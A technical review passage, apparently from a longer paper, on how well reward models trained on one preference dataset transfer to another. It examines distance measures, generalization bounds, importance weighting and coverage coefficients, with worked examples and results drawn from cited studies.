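Preference datasets are easy for a classifier to tell apart. Le and colleagues found that preferred responses average 56 tokens in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 389 in HelpSteer3. Suppose, for illustration, that lengths follow exponential distributions with those means. A classifier that labels every response above 127 tokens "HelpSteer3" would be wrong 19% of the time, which gives a proxy distance of 1.24 from length alone. A language model that also sees topic, vocabulary, formatting and prompt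 length would probably be wrong on very few examples. If its error were 2%, the proxy distance would be 1.92, and half of that would add 96 percentage points to the bound.

Values this close to the maximum are also useless for ranking the dataset pairs. Lowering the classifier's error from 2% to 1% raises the proxy from 1.92 to 1.96, and that difference may depend more on the classifier's training than on the datasets. A proxy that used only the features reward models base their scores on might separate the pairs more, but nobody seems to have published one for these datasets.

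### One distance for two directions

The divergence $d$, the proxy A-distance and the Wasserstein distance each have the same value for a pair of datasets, whichever is the source, but the losses depend on the direction of transfer.

To see how much a single number per pair could explain, let $m$ be the average of a pair's two losses and $h$ half the difference between them, so that the losses are $m+h$ and $m-h$. The best a symmetric distance can do is predict $m$ for both. If $\bar m$ is the average over all twelve transfers, the variation splits into two parts:

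$$\sum(\text{loss}-\bar m)^2 = 2\sum(m-\bar m)^2 + 2\sum h^2$$

The sum on the left runs over the twelve transfers and those on the right over the six pairs. These are the values for Llama, in points:

| Datasets A and B | Gap, A → B | Gap, B → A | Average m | h for gaps (size) | h for drops (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3; HH-RLHF, helpful | 11.7 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| HelpSteer3; UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
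| HH-RLHF, helpful; UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless; PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless; RAIL | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF; RAIL | 9.9 | −7.2 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

A symmetric distance can explain at most 43% of the variance in the target-relative gaps (a correlation of 0.65), because the shared part is 163.5 and the directional part is 218.8. It can explain at most 8% of the variance in the source-relative drops (a correlation of 0.28), because the directional part is 1,979.7 and the shared part is still 163.5. The shared part is the same because a drop equals the gap plus the difference between the source's and the target's own-trained accuracy, and that difference changes sign when the direction reverses.

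Pairing up twelve unrelated numbers at random gives an average shared part of 5/11, or 45%, so even 43% is no sign of hidden structure. The results for Qwen are nearly the same, at 42% for gaps and 9% for drops.

Among the helpfulness datasets alone, the shared part of the gaps is 76%, so a symmetric distance could in principle predict those gaps well. Among the harmlessness datasets it is below 1%, mostly because of PKU-SafeRLHF. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF does poorly on the other test sets, and both models trained on other datasets beat it on its own test set.

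#### A plain baseline

Averaging the losses of the two models trained on other datasets gives one number per target, instead of one per pair of datasets. This also uses six numbers for twelve losses. The averages account for 80% of the variance in gaps and 78% of the variance in drops, so the choice of test set matters more than which datasets are paired.

Both calculations describe losses that are already known. One possible prediction is that a model will be as accurate on the target as on its source, but this is off by 12.1 points on average. Using the accuracy of the target's own model as the prediction reduces the average error to 6.7 points, and using the other foreign model's accuracy on the same target reduces it to 4.6. These two predictions require labeled target pairs, however, and divergences are appealing because they don't.

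Six dataset pairs are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not independent because they share datasets. Even if they were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 between a distance and the average loss would be compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.9. The limits of 43% and 8% apply only to symmetric distances, so they do not constrain the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can differ between the two directions.

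#### Choosing between two sources

Someone with a fixed target may only need to know which training set to use, and a symmetric distance could still identify it. To identify the better training set for all six Llama targets, the distance would have to rank HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback as the closest pair of helpfulness datasets, and HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 as the farthest apart. Among the harmlessness datasets, it would have to rank HH-RLHF and RAIL as the closest pair, and HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as the farthest apart.

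The average length of the preferred response happens to meet these conditions. The differences are 114, 219 and 333 tokens for helpfulness and 9, 35 and 44 for harmlessness, in the required order. The source with the more similar length is the better one for all six Llama targets and for five of the six Qwen targets. Randomly ordered distances would get all six right about once in 36 attempts.

The rule is worth following up, but these results don't test it because it was derived from them after they were known. Average prompt length does about as well (five of six for Llama, six of six for Qwen), but using the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer gives the wrong source for two of the three harmlessness targets. Similarity in response length also predicts the size of the loss poorly. The logarithm of the ratio between average response lengths has a correlation of 0.54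 with Llama's gaps and 0.23 with its drops.

### Direct tests on reward models

Several studies come close to the missing experiment. Pukdee and colleagues compare four training sets on one target but explain the accuracies with connectivity and reward margins, not a divergence. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares preference datasets by effective sample size, robustness to label noise and information content, and tests the resulting reward models on their own distribution and on a benchmark. Each of these measures describes a single dataset, so its value does not depend on the target.

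*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does measure a distance. It uses an ensemble of reward models to score responses from language models trained directly on preferences. The language models were trained with different settings of $\beta$, a parameter that normally keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The distance for each response is one minus the cosine similarity between its embedding in a reward model and the average embedding of a sample from UltraFeedback, on which the reward models were trained. Responses from models with higher $\beta$ were closer to the training data (rank correlation −1.00), yet the ensemble's uncertainty rose with $\beta$ (rank correlation +1.00). The paper attributes this rise in uncertainty to the low diversity of the responses.

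The result concerns uncertainty rather than accuracy, and the shift comes from changing the language model, not the preference dataset. Still, it counts against the simple expectation that a reward model becomes more reliable as its inputs get closer to its training data. Distance to an average is also a crude measure, since a narrow cluster of unusual responses can lie near the center of a broad distribution.

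### Evidence from other language tasks

Researchers have tested divergences more thoroughly on tasks where the answer is a label instead of a preference. In 2019, Elsahar and Gallé used measures related to the proxy A-distance to predict drops in sentiment analysis and part-of-speech tagging, which marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, describe that study as the closest to their own and extend the comparison to twelve measures, about 130 transfers and a third task, finding names of people, places and organizations in text. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on each source and correlated its drops on the other datasets with each measure. A selection:

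| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The Jensen–Shannon and Rényi divergences here compare the frequencies of common words in the two datasets, so they need no neural network. No measure was best for every task. The proxy A-distance was the most consistent, but a correlation of 0.48 corresponds to only 23% of the variance. The best correlation, 0.72, corresponds to about half.

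Kashyap and colleagues also tested whether each dataset forms a separate cluster of text. Most didn't, and many texts resembled those in another dataset at least as much as those in their own. They warn that where datasets aren't separate domains, other differences, such as how often each label occurs, may account for the drops.

Their study looked only at drops measured against the source. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, measured both the source-relative drop and the target-relative gap, in more than 14,000 transfers across seven tasks and 21 models. They calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from word frequencies and averaged its rank correlations with the losses over models. These are the results for fine-tuned models:

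| Task | Mean loss (points) | Divergence and drop | Divergence and gap | Difference in own accuracy and drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Inference between sentences | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question writing | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
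| Summarization | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title writing | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The last column uses the accuracy of the source's own model minus that of the target's own model, which shows whether the target is harder. In five of the seven tasks, this difference predicts the drop almost completely, while the divergence hardly predicts it. The difference also accounts for 83% of the variance in the Llama reward models' drops, but only 6% of the variance in their gaps.

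In all seven tasks, the divergence correlates more strongly with the gap than with the drop. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap is the more reliable measure of robustness, but part of the difference is arithmetic. Over a complete matrix, the differences in own accuracy cancel between the two directions, so a symmetric distance has the same covariance with drops as with gaps. Its ordinary correlation is therefore weaker with the loss that varies more. In the Llama matrix, the drops vary 2.4 times as much as the gaps, so any symmetric distance correlates 2.4 times as strongly with the gaps as with the drops.

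Divergence also predicts losses best where they are large. Its correlation with the gap is clearest for the two sentiment tasks and nearly vanishes for question answering, where models lose almost nothing. Llama's average loss of 4.9 points would put reward models near the first row, so divergence may predict their losses too. However, annotators usually agree on whether a word is a noun, while two groups of judges can prefer different responses to the same prompt, and no distance computed from the prompts and responses alone can detect that disagreement.

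### How tight the bounds get for neural networks

Work on image classification suggests that when a bound is far too high for reward models, the problem is not specific to preference data. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 published bounds and find that none of the original papers calculated the value of its whole bound. They then calculate four bounds themselves, under conditions that should favor the theory.

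One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mixture of plain and colored images, and the other was to identify chest X-rays that had no disease finding. The source and target were different mixtures of the same collections, which guarantees covariate shift and ensures that no image is more than about 11 times as likely under the target as under the source. All four bounds still exceeded 100% error on both tasks.

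The main culprit was not the distance between domains but the penalty for learning from a finite sample. These are PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a network drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ centered on the trained weights. The penalty compares $\rho$ with a distribution $\pi$ that must not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound:

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m}$$

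Here $m$ is the number of those examples, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $\gamma$ is an adjustable constant between 0 and 1. Training moves the weights far from an arbitrary starting distribution, so the divergence in the numerator becomes very large. Some bounds also multiply the penalty by a measure of domain shift.

Breitholtz and Johansson reduced it by training a network for one pass on part of the source data and centering $\pi$ on the result. They continued training on all the source data and evaluated the bound on the part not used in the first step. Some bounds then fell below 100% and came fairly close to the actual error. The tightest bound included a term that requires target labels. The second tightest, based on importance weights, didn't require them, but the experiment assumed that the weights were known exactly.

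The calculated bounds were of limited use for choosing a model. They weren't lowest at the point in training where target error was lowest, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. They did tend to be lower for the network designs that performed better on the target, but the comparison covered only three designs, and Breitholtz and Johansson call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on this. One of the four bounds was dominated by a distance between the input images, which is the same for every network and so can't help choose between them.

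Labeled target data makes tight guarantees easy to get. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends its main result to a new distribution of prompts by scoring a sample of answers from that distribution. This works for tasks such as mathematics or programming, where a program can check answers to new problems. No program can check preferences this way, so people or a trusted model would have to judge the sample.

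The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was wrong on 39.0% of 2,332 test pairs from HH-RLHF. Treating these pairs as a random sample and applying Hoeffding's inequality again gives an upper bound of 41.8% on the model's true error there, with 95% confidence. The domain-adaptation bound for the same transfer is about 69% plus half the divergence.

### Guarantees, design guides and forecasts

Defenders of the bounds can reply that they are meant as worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. Such a guarantee has to cover the most unfavorable labels and models its assumptions allow, so the error in a typical case should be lower. None of the measured errors exceeds the bound. The theory can still be useful for choosing what an algorithm should try to reduce. Kashyap and colleagues list dozens of papers that use divergences this way, to learn representations in which the domains look alike. *Aligning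 LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* applies this approach to preferences.

That reply is fair to the theorems, but it means the evidence has to come from experiments. DIAL's success can't count as evidence for its bound, because the theorem behind the method is false. The bounds also don't imply that the closest dataset transfers best, so the common advice to train on whichever dataset is closest to the target needs separate evidence.

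A direct test would be feasible. Twelve preference datasets give 66 dataset pairs and 132 transfers, counting both directions. Since each trained model can be tested on every target, using three base models with three random seeds each would require 108 training runs. For comparison, Le and colleagues report about 2,400 GPU-hours for all their experiments, which included several training methods and two model families. Every training set should have the same number of preference pairs, perhaps 7,500, so that effects of dataset size aren't mistaken for effects of distance between datasets.

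Before looking at any accuracies, the researchers would fix a list of distances: the proxy A-distance from a text classifier and from the reward model's embeddings, a divergence of word frequencies, a directional measure such as Kullback–Leibler, and the difference in response length. They would also record how often the trained reward models disagree on each dataset, which would give a lower bound on $d$. One panel of judges would relabel a few hundred pairs from every dataset. If distance predicted accuracy drops well under the panel's labels but badly under the original ones, the likely reason would be differences in labeling.

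The analysis should hold out one dataset at a time, as both source and target, and compare each distance's predictions with those based on source accuracy and on a small labeled target sample. It should score predictions of the gap, the drop and the best source for each target separately, since a distance may predict some of these better than others. With 66 independent pairs, an observed correlation of 0.5 would put the true value between about 0.3 and 0.7. Because some pairs share a dataset, the range would be somewhat wider, but still far narrower than with six pairs.

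## Can reweighting the training pairs correct the shift?

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which gives source pairs more weight in training if they are of a kind that is rare in the source and common in the target. The method requires an estimate of how much more likely each source pair is under the target distribution than under the source, but it doesn't require preference labels from the target.

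### Weights for preference pairs

The probability of a record with prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$ is the product of the comparison distribution (how often the pair appears, whichever response won) and the labeling rule:

$$P(x,y,y') = \tilde P(x,\{y,y'\})\;\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

Write $\ell$ for the log loss on a record. Multiplying and dividing by the source probability turns the expected target loss into a source average:

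$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \sum P_S\,\frac{P_T}{P_S}\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\tilde P_T\,\omega_T}{\tilde P_S\,\omega_S}$$

If both datasets have the same labeling rule, $\omega_T$ and $\omega_S$ cancel. The weight is then the density ratio $\tilde P_T/\tilde P_S$, which doesn't depend on which response won.

Suppose 80% of source pairs concern short prompts and 20% long ones, and the target has the opposite mix. Short-prompt pairs get a weight of 20/80 = 0.25 and long-prompt pairs a weight of 80/20 = 4. A model with an average loss of 0.4 on short prompts and 0.8 on long ones has a source loss of 0.48 and a target loss of 0.72. The weighted source loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as the target loss.

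The derivation requires the source and target to have the same labeling rule. Otherwise, weighting by the density ratio gives the loss on the target's pairs as the source's judges would label them. For example, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF apply to identical comparisons, so every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. The source must also cover the target, so that every comparison with positive probability in the target has positive probability in the source, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of pair that the source lacks.

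### When weights change what the model learns

Even when both conditions hold, weighting may make no difference in the long run. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the expected Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus the average mismatch between the model and the labeling rule, with each pair counted as often as it occurs. With weights, the same decomposition becomes

$$C' + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P_S}\Big[w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

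If some reward function in the class reproduces the labeling rule exactly, its mismatch is zero on every pair. It therefore minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights, so weighted and unweighted training have the same limit. Pukdee and colleagues show that in this case ordinary training recovers the labeling rule for almost every comparison that occurs in the source.

Weighting can even do harm when the model class contains the truth, because it only makes the estimate noisier. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal in this case, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues recount in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021).

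When no reward function in the class fits the rule, training has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and weights change the terms of the trade. Take the earlier example of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each by nine to one:

| | $a$ against $b$ | $b$ against $c$ | $c$ against $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source pairs | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Share of target pairs | 10% | 45% | 45% |
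| Weight | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 |

Without weights, the model ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$ and gives up accuracy on the rare comparison of $c$ with $a$. Its expected accuracy is 82% on the source but only 54% on the target. With weights, it ranks $b$ above $c$ above $a$, and its expected accuracy on the target rises to 82%.

The possible gain from reweighting depends on how badly the model class fits the labeling rule. A large language model can represent far more rules than a small one, so reweighting has less to correct unless the preferences are cyclic. With limited data, reweighting can also change the result when the class contains the rule, but it helps only if the benefit outweighs the extra noise.

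### What weighting costs in data

Weighted training relies most on the few pairs with large weights, so the dataset is in effect smaller. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size. If the size of the loss is unrelated to the weight, weighting multiplies the mean square of the terms being averaged by $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, and $n$ weighted pairs are about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}$$

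unweighted ones. In the example with short and long prompts, the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 10,000 pairs count for about 3,100.

When training pairs are reweighted, their effective number falls steeply as the datasets get further apart. Suppose the datasets differ in a single feature, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both, and the two means are $\Delta$ apart. The mean squared weight is then $e^{\Delta^2}$. When $\Delta = 2$, this is about 55, and 50,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 916 unweighted ones. When $\Delta = 3$, it is about 8,100, and the effective number drops to about 6. For comparison, the UltraFeedback training split that Le and colleagues used has 53,748 pairs.

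Small differences in many features can hurt reweighting as much as a large difference in one. When the features are independent, their squared distances add, so sixteen features whose means each differ by half a standard deviation have the same effect as one feature whose means differ by two standard deviations.

This problem is severe for text because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the target model gives every token of a 100-token response 1.05 times the probability the source model does, the ratio for the response is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. For a pair of such responses, it is about 17,000. Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, and at that length the ratio for a single response would be about 175 million.

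Reweighting also reduces the effective number of training pairs more in one direction than in the other. Suppose again that the lengths of preferred responses follow exponential distributions, with means of 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Weighting HelpSteer3 to match HH-RLHF's lengths gives a mean squared weight of 3.7, so its 17,708 training pairs would count as about 4,700. In the other direction the mean squared weight is infinite, because very long responses are so rare in HH-RLHF that the few present would need enormous weights. Under this assumption, the mean squared weight is infinite whenever the source mean is no more than half the target mean. Llama's measured gaps in the two directions are nevertheless almost equal, so a larger reduction in effective training pairs doesn't imply a larger transfer loss.

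#### A bound based on the mean squared weight

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri turned this cost into a guarantee in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). They assume that the weights are known exactly and consider one model fixed in advance. Let $\hat R_w$ be its weighted error on $m$ source examples and $M$ the largest possible weight. With probability $1-\delta$, its target error is at most

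$$\hat R_w + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

For large samples the last term dominates, and it depends on $m$ only through the effective sample size, $m/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. In the example with 10,000 pairs on short and long prompts, the two added terms total 4.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 without any shift.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the mean squared weight isn't an artifact of the proof. For some model classes, the largest difference between weighted source error and target error is at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-1)/4m}$ with some fixed positive probability. When the weights have no upper limit but their mean square is finite, their guarantee still holds but converges more slowly, at a rate of $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$.

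In their experiment, source and target were mixtures of normal distributions in two dimensions. Weighted training succeeded when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. At 0.3 times, the mean squared weight was infinite, and test error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points had nearly all the weight and determined the result.

Capping large weights is a common precaution, but capping the largest 1% made the results worse in the easier version of the task. Replacing each weight with the average of similar weights worked better. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives unweighted training, a power of 1 gives full weighting, and values in between reduce the noise but correct only part of the shift.

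### Weights that fade during training

Reweighting can also lose its effect when a neural network is trained for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After enough passes through the data, most weight ratios no longer had an effect. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Penalizing large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

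The likely cause is the log loss. Once a model ranks a training pair correctly by a wide margin $z$, the loss is about $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 points from the margin. If the model can get every training pair right, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, so a difference of 5.5 points eventually becomes negligible.

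*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the weighted loss approaches the classifier with the widest margin, whatever the weights. This result can apply to a reward model with a linear head on fixed embeddings, because the difference between two responses' scores is a linear function of the difference between their embeddings. With tens of thousands of noisy preferences, such a head probably can't get every pair right, so the weights should continue to matter. A fully fine-tuned model might memorize every pair, and the weights could then lose their effect.

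Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replied that the loss function is at fault, not the size of the network. They used a loss that falls off like $1/z$ for large margins $z$. A weight of 4 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, which matters however large the margins become. On image data with unbalanced classes or misleading correlations, this loss gave higher test accuracy than the weighted log loss, by up to 9%. In their theoretical analysis, the weights that worked were roughly the cube of the density ratio, so weights that give an unbiased estimate of the target loss may not produce the best classifier.

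In the newest reply, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With the weighted loss, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods end at the same solution, and weighting only evens out the speed of learning.

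None of these experiments used a reward model, and most weighted whole classes. Preference pairs have no rare class, so the weights would have to favor certain kinds of comparison. The argument about margins still applies, but reward models usually train for only a few passes over their data (three in the experiments by Le and colleagues), so training may well stop before the weights lose their effect.

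### When the density ratio is known

Importance weighting is most natural within RLHF, where the reward model learns from the original language model $\pi^1$'s responses but later scores those of an updated version $\pi^i$. Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama correct for this shift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

If the prompts and the judges stay the same, their probabilities cancel from the ratio. The two responses to a prompt are independent samples, so the weight is

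$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y^+\mid x)\;\pi^i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi^1(y^+\mid x)\;\pi^1(y^-\mid x)}$$

Both language models can compute these probabilities, so no density estimation is needed. Coverage also holds, at least formally, because a language model gives every possible response a positive probability. The method alternates between training the language model on 100,000 samples with the current reward model and retraining the reward model on the original preference pairs with new weights. This requires no new responses or preferences. A run that used three reward models in turn took 653 minutes instead of 549.

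The team first tried this on an artificial problem in which a response is a point in the plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the original reward model became inaccurate and the true reward stopped improving. Retraining with the full density ratios made the reward model accurate near the new policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. A network this small can't fit the true reward everywhere, so weights should matter most in this setting.

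For language models, the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model took the place of human judges. It labeled the training pairs and then judged how often the trained model's response beat a reference response. These are the win rates in percent:

| Task and language model | Ordinary RLHF | Two reward models | Three reward models |
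|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of two to three points, and each of the other rows reports a single run. The gains are large for summaries and modest for the chatbot. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judgments instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

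Importance weights probably did not produce these gains, because the weights were so close to 1 that training was almost the same as without them. Ackermann and colleagues limit each ratio to 10 by dividing by a mixture of the two models' probabilities, then raise it to the power 0.001 to control the noise. The largest possible weight is therefore $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a pair with a ratio of one in a million gets a weight of 0.986.

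The method also penalizes the language model for moving away from its most recent version, rather than from its original version as RLHF normally does. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. The new penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining difference is small enough that it could be partly chance. In another test, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

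The paper doesn't compare against a run with the new penalty and retrained reward models but equal weights. A newly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the previous one, so replacing it might help even with equal weights. The paper also doesn't give the pairwise accuracy of the retrained reward models on the language tasks, so we can't tell from these results how much of the shift the weights corrected.

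The theory behind the method shows why the team had to compromise. Its bound on the excess loss of the weighted reward model grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$:

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R} + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}$ measures the flexibility of the model class and $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The team trained on 278,496 pairs. With that many and a largest weight of 17,000, the second term alone is about 87 times the largest possible loss at 95% confidence. Flattening the weights makes the bound small again, but it then applies to a different loss from the one on the new model's responses.

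### Coverage coefficients

The mean squared weight also limits how much the error of an unweighted reward model can grow. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Kenton Tang, Yuzhu Chen and Fengxiang He define the coverage coefficient

$$\mathcal{C} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of single prompt–response combinations behind the reward model's training data, $D_\theta$ is the distribution that the updated language model produces, and $w$ is their density ratio. Let $e$ be the learned reward minus the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

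$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\big| \le \mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the distribution has not shifted. For the normal distributions two standard deviations apart, it is about 7.4. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square training error of 0.05 would then mean an average error of at most 0.37 after the shift. At three standard deviations, the coefficient is 90 and the limit is 4.5, which is useless because errors on that scale can't exceed 1.

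Tang, Chen and He also separate the change in prompts from the change in responses:

$$\mathcal{C} \le \mathcal{C}_{\text{prompt}} \times \mathcal{C}_{\text{pol}}$$

$\mathcal{C}_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root-mean-square density ratio for prompts, and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{pol}}$ is the same quantity for responses, taken at the worst prompt. If they are 2 and 3, the root-mean-square ratio for prompts and responses together is at most their product, 6. Preferences on new prompts are needed when $\mathcal{C}_{\text{prompt}}$ is large, and preferences on new responses when $\mathcal{C}_{\text{pol}}$ is large.

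Besides coverage, the theory assumes that $\mathcal{C}$ is finite and that a single true reward applies to both distributions. It also starts from the squared error against that true reward, which preference data can't determine because pairs determine only differences between scores. A reward model can thus rank every pair correctly and still have a large squared error. The coefficient therefore limits the error in average reward during RLHF but provides little direct information about pairwise accuracy on another dataset.

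The coverage coefficient also understates how much weighting pairs reduces a dataset's effective size. Suppose the mean squared ratio is 1.01 for each token, regardless of the preceding tokens. Over 100 tokens it compounds to 2.7 for one response, so the coverage coefficient is only 1.6. For two independent responses to the same prompt, the mean squared weight is 7.3, and a dataset would lose about 86% of its effective size.

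### Weighting one public dataset to match another

No published study appears to have weighted one public preference dataset to match another. The method by Ackermann and colleagues can't be used for this because it requires the original model's probability for every training response, a limitation they acknowledge. But UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 each mix responses from 17 models, and Reddit users wrote the responses in SHP. The prompts also differ between datasets, so the prompt probabilities no longer cancel out of the weights.

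Weighted Preference Optimization (2024), a method for training language models directly on preferences, omits the unknown probability and weights each response by its probability under the current model alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the original model chose uniformly among all responses. They describe the method's advantage over the unweighted version as consistent, but it did better in only three of six settings in their main results.

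The alternative is to estimate the ratio from samples. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), direct estimation of the ratio has become the dominant approach, in preference to estimating two densities and dividing. A classifier that tells the two datasets apart can do this. If it has learned from equal numbers of source and target pairs and gives a source pair the probability $c$ of coming from the target, the estimated weight is

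$$\hat w = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

A classifier probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives 999, so an error of 0.9 percentage points can change a weight tenfold.

The classifier's error rate also shows how little data would be left. Suppose it mislabels a share $e$ of the pairs from each dataset. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separately to the pairs it calls "source" and those it calls "target" gives

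$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] \ge \frac{1}{e(1-e)} - 3$$

With a classifier error rate of 10%, the mean squared weight is at least 8, and with 2% it is at least 48. If a classifier could tell HelpSteer3 from HH-RLHF with 2% error, as supposed earlier, HelpSteer3's training pairs would have an effective sample size of at most about 370, even if the weights were exact.

Better estimators can't remove this limit, because it applies even to the true ratio. Telescoping ratio estimation is designed for distributions too far apart to compare in one step. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops the common assumption that ratios are bounded or known exactly. Both address the error in estimating large weights, but a large weight still makes the result depend on very few pairs.

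Weighting on fewer features would leave more data. Matching only response lengths would keep about 4,700 of HelpSteer3's pairs in the idealized calculation above. But it would correct only the part of the shift that length captures, and pairs of the same length would still differ in topic and style.

The same weights could in principle be used to predict a model's accuracy on a new dataset without retraining it. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which the survey also covers, does this by estimating target error from weighted source examples. HelpSteer3 has 915 test pairs in the splits by Le and colleagues. If the mean squared weight were 48, those pairs would give only as much information as about 19 unweighted pairs, and the standard error of the predicted accuracy would be about 11 points. The actual loss in accuracy from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF is about the same size, 11.7 points, so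 the prediction would be too imprecise to be useful even if the judges in both datasets followed the same rule.

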